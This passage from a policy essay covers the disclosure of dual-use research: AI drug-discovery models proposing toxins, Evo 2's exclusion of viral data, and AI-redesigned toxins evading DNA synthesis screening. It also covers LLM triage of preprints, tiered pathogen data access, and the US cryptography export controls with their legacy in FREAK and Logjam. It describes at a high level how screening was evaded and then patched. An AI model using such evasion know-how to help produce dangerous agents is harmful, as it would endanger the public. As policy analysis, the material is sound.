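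Dual-use reasoning served the board badly when members chose a remedy. In December they compared the good and bad uses of the full papers, found the balance unfavorable, and recommended redaction on the assumption that somebody could carry it out. They had not asked whether the withheld details would reach health officials or stay secret. Those questions depend on channels, law and what other people already know, which a comparison of uses does not cover. Such a comparison also leaves out accidents, because an accident is not a use.

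The ban on funding addresses accidents more directly than any form of redaction could, but it also prevents researchers from learning whatever the prohibited experiments would have taught. It helps much less when a team reaches a dangerous result unexpectedly. Under the 2026 policy, the team must stop work immediately and notify its funder within 24 hours. The team and journal editors then largely decide what to publish, and the editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. If they decided that only health officials should see the methods, they would face the problem that the NSABB could not solve in 2012, because the policy creates no channel for sharing them.

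## AI tools and data for biology: what has been withheld and what published

The 2026 American policy exempts most purely computational biology, so people who build a model, compile a dataset or design a protein on a computer usually decide for themselves what to publish. The rules for pathogens would fit their work badly. A list of dangerous agents can't name a protein that no organism has ever made, and *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* finds the same gap in new laws on DNA orders. A list of dangerous results suits an experiment with a few foreseeable outcomes, but a general model may have thousands of users with purposes its makers never considered. Containment wouldn't work, because anyone can copy a published file.

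The danger of accidents is smaller, since a computation can't infect anyone until somebody builds its output. Deciding early still has an advantage, because developers can leave data out before they train a model but can't take back weights that other people have downloaded.

### The drug-discovery warning of 2022

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to search for new medicines, published a warning that the same software could propose poisons. As an experiment, they had run a drug-discovery model in reverse, and it generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*. They described the experiment but withheld the molecules.

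Publishing the warning but withholding the list of molecules was probably right. The warning alerted drug companies and regulators to a possible misuse. It also alerted attackers, but anyone able to repeat the experiment already knew the field well. The list would mainly have helped chemists who could make a molecule but couldn't run the model, and it is hard to name a defender who needed all of it. The list may also have been less useful to an attacker than its length suggests, because nobody had made the molecules to test the predictions.

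The team had no way to fix the model before publishing, because the same predictions that help drug developers avoid toxicity can help someone find a poison. So protection has to come from the people who sell chemicals and run laboratories. MIT Technology Review reports that many scientists think current safeguards against AI-assisted weapons are good enough. If they are right, publishing the warning added little risk.

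### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model that learns to predict the next letter in a stretch of DNA, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. It has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on more than 9.3 trillion letters from all the main branches of life, according to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*. Its makers released it in 2025 and left out of the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms with complex cells, including people, other animals, plants and fungi.

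The omission had the intended effect. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. The protein model ESM3 also got noticeably worse at virus-related tasks when its developers left out viral proteins. Leaving out data is only a partial safeguard, because people who have the missing data can use it to train a published model further.

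Defenders also lose something, because a model that predicts how human viruses mutate would help vaccine developers. Biologists already use related tools against disease. For example, *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that attach to influenza virus or to the virus that causes COVID-19, which could lead to new treatments. Evo 2's makers gave up some of this benefit even though no rule required them to.

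Few other developers seem to have taken precautions. *The Homology Trap* (Shaping Tomorrow, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI found documented safeguards in only 3.2 percent of 1,196 biological AI models. Many of the others may be harmless, and some developers may have taken precautions without documenting them. But roughly one model in five is a retrained version of an earlier one, so a decision to skip safeguards can affect later models too. The unilateralist's curse also applies here, because a team that leaves out dangerous data achieves little if another team includes it in an equally good model.

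### Repairing DNA screening before publication

Biologists who need a particular stretch of DNA usually order it from a company. The company's software compares the order with sequences from known toxins and pathogens and flags close matches for review. The check matters because making the DNA turns a design on a computer into a physical substance.

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer there, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used AI to redesign a well-known toxin so that its sequence changed while its shape, and perhaps its effect, stayed the same. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* likens this to paraphrasing a sentence. Almost all the redesigned sequences passed the checks used by DNA synthesis companies. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security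 Council, advised the team not to distribute the paper, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

The pair then recruited DNA companies, makers of screening software and biosecurity specialists for a larger study, which *Science* published in October 2025. The group generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. It used open-source design software, Horvitz notes in a summary also titled *The Paraphrase Project*. The group ran the variants through four screening tools. It made none of the proteins and used computer predictions to judge which variants were more likely to work.

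The tools flagged nearly all of the original proteins but did much worse on the variants. *Made-to-order bioweapons?* reports that one tool missed more than 75 percent of the variants. The team's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives an average detection rate of 97 percent after the upgrades, but only for the variants judged more likely to work. That rate is a good measure of safety only if the predictions about which variants would work are sound, which a study done entirely on computers couldn't establish.

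The group borrowed its approach to disclosure from computer security. Horvitz writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that it spent ten months working confidentially with its partners on tests and patches, and delayed publication until the patches were widely in use. Jake Beal, who worked on the patches at the research company RTX BBN Technologies, asked early on whom the group could safely tell. The members decided that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be worth including.

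The researchers still had to decide how much to publish. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. The researchers published the paper and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva.

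IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access must state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. The group also wrote rules for releasing material once the danger has passed, and gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running. Horvitz believes no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

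This is close to what the NSABB wanted for the bird flu papers and couldn't find. It was easier to arrange here, though, because the people who most needed the data were a small number of screening specialists, many of whom had helped produce it. DNA companies also already had the main benefit, a patch, by the time the paper appeared. In 2012 the people who needed the details worked in flu laboratories around the world, and they had nothing else to protect them in the meantime.

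Managed access also has limits. The design models are open-source and the idea is now public, so a capable protein designer could redo much of the work. Like Urbina's decision, managed access mainly hinders people who couldn't redo the work themselves. It also lets a committee decide who may check a published result, which worries scientists who value reproducibility, although they can at least apply for access.

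### Why a repair was possible

The group could arrange a fix because the weakness it had found was in a defense. Only a few suppliers write the screening software, and they can update it much as other software companies update theirs. The group could therefore warn the people able to fix the weakness without warning everyone, and it could use its collection of variants to check whether each patch worked.

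Urbina's team had found that a useful model could do something dangerous, and no update could have removed the danger without making the model less useful. Evo 2's makers acted before release, but they could only limit their own model. They could not prepare the public for what a more complete model might help someone design, just as the flu researchers could not have vaccinated everyone before publishing.

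The patch left people as vulnerable to toxins and the design models as capable as before. It helps only when DNA orders are screened, and in many places screening is still voluntary. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes a shift toward legal requirements in the United States, with parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Laboratories can also buy machines to make DNA themselves, without placing an order. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, who took part in the study, says in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that a 2023 executive order encourages makers of this equipment to screen their customers.

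The patches may not keep working, either. A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), put the patched tools through a harder test. Two of the four did well without further changes, and the other two improved after more upgrades. The paper concludes that the tools work against today's widely used design software, and cites a laboratory study with harmless proteins that also suggests this. But the tools still look for resemblance to known threats, so they would fail against software that could design working proteins with very little resemblance to natural ones.

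*Beyond sequence similarity* proposes that screeners predict what a sequence does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Wittmann and colleagues say no such system is ready for use. In *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, Jaime Yassif of the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative calls the original study a model for the future but adds that screening will have to keep evolving. That seems right, and it means the approach works only as long as patches can keep up.

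It also depended on keeping the weakness secret for ten months. The Linux flaw Dirty Frag stayed secret for only hours before it was discovered independently. Far fewer people were probably testing DNA screening in 2023 than were looking for flaws in Linux. A team that found a similar weakness today would be unwise to count on ten months of secrecy.

### Searching preprints for dangerous content

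All three teams knew they had something sensitive. Most biologists have less reason to ask whether their work is sensitive, and many post their papers on preprint servers such as bioRxiv, which check submissions quickly and leave close review to journals. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much dual-use material reaches the public this way.

Researchers collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025. A keyword search for dangerous agents, techniques and policy terms left 2,361, or 4.5 percent. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria came from policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), three covered pandemic pathogens and five covered risky technical detail. The model scored each paper three times, and the researchers flagged any paper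 that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

The pipeline flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers it scored, or 23.2 percent. All of the scored papers had already matched a worrying keyword, so this rate is a poor estimate for biology as a whole. If the other 1,361 keyword matches resembled these 1,000, the pipeline would have flagged about 550 papers in total, or 1 percent of the original collection. Among the 232 flagged papers, 114 met the threshold on a DURC criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on technical detail, with some overlap.

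Even the 1 percent figure is uncertain, because the number of flagged papers could depend heavily on which model does the scoring. When the researchers ran a second model, gpt-oss-120b, on the same papers, its average score was 0.19, against 1.16 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's scores also varied across its three runs. Agreement between the runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. By the researchers' count, only eight of the 17 criteria reached the 0.67 usually required for even tentative conclusions. The paper also gives several criteria different names in different tables, which makes it hard to tell what some of these figures describe.

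As a check, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score 500 random bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had rejected. The scores were near zero, so the model can evidently tell flu research from unrelated subjects such as botany, but that is much easier than judging danger. The worked example in the model's instructions gave scores of 4 and 5 on several criteria to a study comparing how bird flu strains from a person, a cow and a mountain lion spread among hamsters, which is the kind of study health officials badly need. No experts checked the scores on a large scale, and the pipeline did not include the papers' methods sections, where most of the useful detail would be.

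Sharma and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and don't call the flagged papers dangerous. They worry, with some reason, that chatbots could explain technical material to people who couldn't otherwise use it. Several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But the preprint study didn't test whether any flagged paper would give such help.

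It proposes having software pick out submissions for human reviewers, which seems reasonable because a false alarm would only take up a reviewer's time. It also proposes letting journals publish abstracts openly and restrict detailed methods to verified researchers. With so many false alarms likely, that would restrict access to ordinary disease research in the way IBBIS restricts access to a single, carefully examined dataset.

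### Controlling the data instead

Sharma and colleagues would also use their filter to clean AI training data. Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the most sensitive pathogen data before any developer obtains it. Their proposal sorts data into five levels. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, the 1975 meeting where biologists discussed the safety of genetic engineering.

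| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | General make-up of viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed, with a record of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than natural ones | Advance screening, with the tightest security |

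At the upper two levels, researchers would run their code on the data inside a secure computer system and take away only results that had passed a check. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. An independent board would write the rules, which would cover private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them.

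The argument for controlling data is that it is scarce. Many people can now write the code and rent the computers to train a model, but measuring how mutations change a virus takes a laboratory, money and expertise. If few groups produce the most dangerous data, officials could supervise them much as they might supervise DNA companies. Developers could then publish their models more freely, since fewer people would have the data to add dangerous abilities later.

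Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their plan assumes a model will need detailed measurements of what mutations do, but some models already predict how well viruses will thrive from genetic sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, restricting the measurements will matter less. The plan also covers only newly created data, because nobody can withdraw data that is already public.

Restricting pathogen data would also burden defenders. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists complain that some decisions seem arbitrary. Secure systems large enough to train AI models would be expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues propose subsidizing them. They would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak. That exception is sensible, but data released during an outbreak would stay public afterward.

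The boundaries between levels would be difficult to set. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize the DURC rules for asking scientists what they can "reasonably" anticipate, but their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase. They leave the board to replace that phrase with precise lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Those lists could miss a new threat, as lists of agents do.

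The plan also needs other countries to join, since a single public copy abroad would defeat it. Governments that supply virus samples might object if they then had to apply for the resulting data, much as Indonesia did over its flu samples.

These objections are strongest against level 1. Public databases already hold a huge number of virus sequences, and laboratories use them every day to track disease. Level 4 is much easier to justify, because far fewer groups produce such data and fewer defenders need it for daily work. A government that wanted to try the idea could start with level 4 and have a secure system running before the first dataset needed it.

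## Attempts to control the publication and export of cryptography, 1975–2000

The proposal to control pathogen data assumes that only a few groups hold the most dangerous data. Until the mid-1970s, the US government was in roughly that position with encryption, the science of keeping messages secret. It spent the next 25 years trying to slow the spread of that knowledge, first by discouraging academic papers and then by restricting software exports.

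### Why American law treated encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, so longer keys are safer. Each bit (a one or zero) added to a key doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many.

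For decades, governments and armies were almost the only customers for cryptography. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, compare cryptography after the Second World War to nuclear energy, another almost entirely military technology. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the American government. On its advice, the State Department put all cryptography on the list of munitions, in the same legal category as fighter aircraft.

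The Commerce Department kept a separate list of dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, such as copying machines. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study that Congress requested, explains why exporters much preferred that list.

| | Munitions list (State) | Dual-use list (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Broad categories, whatever the buyer's purpose | Products that meet stated performance levels |
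| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Supply from other countries | Officials may ignore it | Officials must consider it |
| Review by a judge | No | Yes |

Calling encryption "dual-use" in this legal sense would therefore have loosened the controls. Under the munitions rules, officials could refuse a license without asking whether the buyer would get the same thing elsewhere. That question is central to judging marginal risk.

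The rules also covered "technical data", meaning information about controlled items. The National Research Council notes that officials had applied this restriction to open scientific meetings inside the United States because a foreigner in the audience might take the information home.

### The papers of 1976 and 1977

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography". Until then, two people who wanted to write to each other in secret had to agree on a key beforehand, which is impractical for strangers on a computer network. Diffie and Hellman showed how they could agree on one over a line that others were tapping. Internet commerce now depends on this technique, called public-key cryptography. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine, the agency "regarded the technique as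 classified" but accepted that the two had not used any secret material. They had discovered it independently, and it became public before anyone could decide whether to keep it secret.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking arms export law. He gave only a home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the agency's new director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress anything and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

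Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, thought publication was legal but could not rule out a prosecution. Hellman remembers Schwartz saying that the university would defend him in court but couldn't go to jail for him. Schwartz also advised against letting Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because a long court case would be harder on a student than on a tenured professor. In October, Merkle and Pohlig stood on stage at Cornell while Hellman presented their work. The government took no action, and by then it had little left to protect, because *Scientific American* had described RSA, a public-key system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in August, and 7,000 readers had requested the technical report.

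The Patent Office had a stronger law. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, through an affiliated foundation, applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida had invented there. Six months later the office forbade Davida to describe its principles to anyone but federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they hoped to sell. Both cases caused an uproar in the press, and the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

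### Inman's case for restraint

Wallerstein sets out several reasons why officials worried. Foreign governments might adopt published ciphers that the NSA couldn't break, or learn from academic papers that their existing ciphers were weak. Someone might also use the research to attack American codes, which the government could replace only slowly. Some of its coding machines dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030.

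This last worry fits the model of a system that is slow to replace, where secrecy works better than publication as long as independent discovery is unlikely. The worry that foreign governments would repair their ciphers does not fit the model. Computer security researchers publish flaws so that people will fix them, but a fix harms an agency that has been reading a foreign ministry's messages.

Inman also wondered why young academics were so interested in encryption, since he recalled that its only early buyers apart from governments were drug dealers. He went to California to ask them. They told him that businesses were about to put valuable information on computers, and that the government was not going to supply the cryptography to protect it. Hellman had already argued to Stanford's lawyer that weak commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security. Some officials saw merit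 in this argument. Wallerstein records a concern that foreign agents could cause economic chaos by tampering with business data, in which case too much secrecy about cryptography would leave the country less safe.

An internal NSA panel gave Inman three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or try for voluntary cooperation. He first wanted a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats some knowledge about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Congress and the Carter administration were trying to reduce the Pentagon's control over trade and research, and the bill made no progress.

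### The voluntary review of papers

The remaining option was cooperation, and in 1980 the American Council on Education formed a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered and rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed.

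In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary trial. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency would reply promptly, explaining as far as it could any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors would not have to follow the advice. Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be the first step toward a compulsory one.

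By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers in this way. It thought two had implications for national security, and settled both cases to the authors' satisfaction. The arrangement lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

The review probably did little damage to the field, since it produced only two objections in 46 papers. It is much harder to say whether it protected anything, because authors who expected an objection could avoid the review, and the most consequential papers had already come out in 1976 and 1977. The NSA itself feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and thought this more likely as more researchers joined the field.

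Wallerstein doubted that other sciences could copy the scheme. Cryptography then had a few dozen active researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency also used cryptography itself and was expert in it. The NSABB, reviewing bird flu papers in 2011, had expertise too, but the field was worldwide and the board's own members disagreed about the danger.

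Reviewing cryptography research at the funding stage worked poorly, as it later did for Fouchier's flu project. The National Science Foundation (NSF) sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, and the NSA approved the one from Ron Rivest that led to RSA. According to the NSA's history, the wording was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat." In 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF that new proposals from Rivest and Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, would probably yield results too damaging to publish, but the NSF funded both.

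### Differential cryptanalysis, a secret that held

Secrecy worked much better for a technique that only IBM and the NSA are known to have had. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. A thief who tapped the line could otherwise record the message authorizing a withdrawal and resend it until the machine was empty. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977.

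In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, wrote that the team knew by 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers like theirs. The attack, differential cryptanalysis, starts with two messages that differ in a way the attacker has chosen. In each of its 16 rounds, DES combines part of the message with part of the key and looks up the result in a set of tables. The attacker doesn't know the key, but it is the same for both messages, so it cancels out when the attacker compares them, and only their difference remains. If the tables turn certain differences into certain others more often than chance would, the attacker can guess how the difference changed from round to round and, with enough pairs of messages, work out the key.

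IBM chose the tables in DES to make such patterns rare. Even after other researchers published the attack, it was useless against DES in practice, because the target's machine would have had to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

IBM published the Data Encryption Standard in full but not the reasons for its design, which would have revealed a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the NSA, the IBM team kept the method secret because it worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if it were published. Academics began to rediscover it in 1988 and published it in 1990, so it stayed secret for about 15 years. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, by Biham and Shamir, puts the IBM team's silence at 18 years, because the team stayed quiet until shortly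 after Biham and Shamir published.

The secrecy harmed people who designed other ciphers without knowing about the attack, but not users of DES, because IBM had strengthened DES against it before release. Researchers used early versions of the attack against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. The NSA had kept the attack secret so that foreign ciphers would remain weak. How much it learned from them is not public, so although the secrecy lasted, its value can't be assessed.

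The silence also made people suspicious. Many thought IBM was hiding a trap door, a deliberate weakness that would let the NSA read messages. Coppersmith says the company was hiding a strength, and the published design criteria support this. But the critics were right that the NSA had interfered. In 1979 Inman publicly called the accusation that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false," but declassified documents show that the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56, which left 256 times fewer keys to try than IBM had first intended.

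### Weak keys for export

The academics had largely won the argument over publishing papers. *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, describes how the NSA then turned its attention to companies building and selling encryption products, where it had better legal tools.

Export rules affected Americans as well as foreigners. Diffie and Landau explain that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and that security is hard to add once a product is finished. Many companies exported weakened versions of their products, according to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*. Keeping a stronger version for the home market cost extra and made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was worse, so many American buyers got weak encryption too. Congress had never passed a law restricting encryption at home, and it would probably have refused to.

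In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the company RSA Data Security agreed on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. The National Research Council's committee could find no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and suspected a political compromise. The agreement also limited the public-key part of a product to 512 bits. Public keys need to be longer because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every value.

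In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. A few months later an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days on one $83,000 machine. That machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days, but trying every 56-bit key would have taken it about 2,700 years.

The NSA had reason to dislike even 40-bit encryption. Its equipment had to select intercepted messages for recording within a fraction of a second. The agency could record encrypted messages and break them later while they were rare enough to stand out, but it could no longer tell which to keep if millions of people used even weak encryption. The 40-bit limit gave users too little protection against a determined eavesdropper and still threatened the agency's ability to search in bulk.

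In 1993 the US government tried to avoid this conflict with Clipper, an encryption system with 80-bit keys and a built-in way for officials to read messages. It became an official standard but sold poorly.

### Books, disks and free speech

Software was also harder to stop at a border than machinery. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. After copies appeared abroad, a federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year before the government dropped the case in 1996 without explanation. MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government had not dared to challenge it. Diffie and Landau suspect that this contributed to the decision to drop the case.

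In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with encryption code printed at the back. Officials said they did not control the book's export. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and they classified the disk as a munition. He sued and lost in 1996. An appeals court later sent the case back without deciding whether the government could treat the disk differently from the book.

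The officials' position had some merit. A disk is ready to use, whereas someone has to type in or scan a printed program and correct the mistakes. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same kind of distinction between a paper and a working tool. But this obstacle only stops people with little skill or patience, and the NSA was mainly interested in foreign governments, any of which could hire someone to type in the code.

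Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that he had a free-speech right to publish the code of a new encryption method online without a license. He won in a district court in 1996 and before a panel of appeals judges in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened because the government changed its rules and persuaded the court that nothing remained to decide. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. A trial judge ruled in 1998 that such code was mainly a functional device. An appeals court reversed that ruling in April 2000, holding that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It returned the case to the lower court without striking down the export rules.

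American courts therefore came closer to ruling on the principle than Dutch courts did over Fouchier's license, but the Supreme Court never heard any of these cases. Even if code is speech, a government can argue that a grave enough danger justifies restricting it.

### How the controls ended

The National Research Council's committee found that wider use of encryption would do the country more good than harm, and recommended that companies be free to export products with 56-bit DES. Thirteen of its 16 members had security clearances and many had careers in government, and opponents of the controls had expected it to side with the administration.

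Late in 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, so the law now treated it as dual-use. Little changed at first. State Department staff moved with it, and companies could export 56-bit products freely only if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain keys. The administration dropped that condition in 1998, but by then customers around the world wanted 128-bit products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the administration loosened the controls further in September 1999, announcing that companies could export encryption of any strength, after a technical review, to most users outside countries it regarded as sponsors of terrorism. The new rules took effect in January 2000.

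Diffie and Landau offer several explanations for the retreat. The internet had created a demand for encryption that politicians couldn't ignore, and a bill to relax the rules had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. Open-source software, which anyone may copy and modify, made the controls hard to enforce, because a foreign programmer could add encryption to an American operating system after it left the country. The armed forces also wanted to buy commercial software, which the export rules were making insecure.

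The rules of 2000 were better designed than the earlier ones. Officials had tried to separate civilian from military encryption by its strength, but a cipher that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message. The new rules depended mainly on the customer. Companies could export ordinary retail products almost anywhere, but they still faced restrictions on selling to foreign governments and on selling equipment for large communications networks, the NSA's main targets.

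### What the delay was worth

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council's committee that they expected to gradually lose the ability to read foreign communications, and that the controls were meant to delay this. By that standard the policy had some success. In the mid-1990s much of the foreign traffic the agency intercepted was still unencrypted, and few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with built-in encryption. Even Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, say the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Most of those years fell in the Cold War, when reading another government's messages could be very valuable.

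It is less clear how much of the delay the controls caused. A survey by Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, and the major powers designed their own ciphers anyway. Most Americans didn't encrypt their messages either, though no export rule prevented them. Inman later recalled that demand outside governments had been so low that the academic discoveries did much less damage than he had feared. If he is right, the papers were less dangerous than the NSA thought in 1977, and the export controls deserve less credit for the intelligence it went on collecting.

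The harm the rules did was easier to see, at least for the companies concerned. In one case reported to the committee, intruders copied the computer files at a multinational company's support office in China. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the rules had made it difficult to install there because the site had a Chinese owner. The rules also weakened Kerberos, a system that checks users' identities when they log in. Identity checks were supposed to be exempt, but to avoid trouble, most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all its encryption code, including the part the identity checks relied on.

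Inman has since changed his priorities. After thieves stole parts of the F-35 fighter jet's design, he told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same decision today, he would ask how quickly the academics could get their systems into use to protect American information.

### FREAK and Logjam

Another harm from the controls appeared 15 years after they ended. In the 1990s, the engineers who designed the protocols for secure web connections included deliberately weak "export-grade" options so that American companies could legally export their products. Later versions dropped these options, but many servers still accepted them, and the code remained in widely used software.

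In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controls part of the network between a browser and a website asks the site for a 512-bit export-grade key and passes it to the browser. A bug in several major programs made the browser accept this weak key even though it hadn't asked for one. An attacker who has already broken the key can then impersonate the site. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) reports that breaking such a key took hours on rented computers, and that many servers reused the same key for days. The NSA's own site was vulnerable, and researchers broke its key for about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015).

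Beurdouche and colleagues estimate that more than 25 percent of all secure web servers still supported the export-grade option that FREAK exploits. Among servers with certificates that browsers trust, the figure was 37 percent and fell to 6.5 percent after the announcement, according to slides published by the French security group OSSIR (2015).

Logjam followed two months later. It again exploited 512-bit export keys, this time in the key-agreement method that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that 8.4 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable, along with 3.4 percent of all servers with trusted certificates. Most of the vulnerable servers used one of two large prime numbers. After a week of preparation for each number, the researchers could break a connection in about 70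 seconds. By August 2016 about 1 percent of servers still supported the weak option, according to Threatpost (2016). DROWN, a third attack that drew on export-grade encryption, was harder to fix. It affected 33 percent of servers when researchers announced it in early 2016 and still affected 16 percent that August.

David Adrian, who helped discover Logjam, argues in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016) that the export rules ended up harming people who used modern encryption. His argument is fair, but these percentages measure exposure rather than damage. Adrian told Threatpost that criminals had probably never used any of the three attacks, though governments might have used FREAK. Programmers also had 15 years to delete the old code. Although the officials of 1992 could hardly have predicted the particular bug behind FREAK, they could have foreseen that a weakness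 built into a worldwide standard would outlast the rule that required it.

### Who counted as the attacker

Sorting uses into good and harmful misled people about encryption. Encryption injures nobody directly, unlike a toxin, which injures its victim whoever releases it. Officials called it misuse when people used encryption to keep the state from reading something. Whether that is harmful depends on whose message it is and who wants to read it.

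The NSA saw a foreign ministry with a good cipher as an adversary gaining an advantage, while the company in China saw encryption as the defense it lacked against the intruder. European governments came to see the NSA itself as the eavesdropper. In the late 1990s, reports about Echelon, a surveillance network led by the United States and Britain, convinced many Europeans that the Americans were spying on their businesses. Denmark had never controlled encryption and France had controlled it strictly, but both now wanted their companies to have more of it. The European Union lifted most of its internal controls in 2000.

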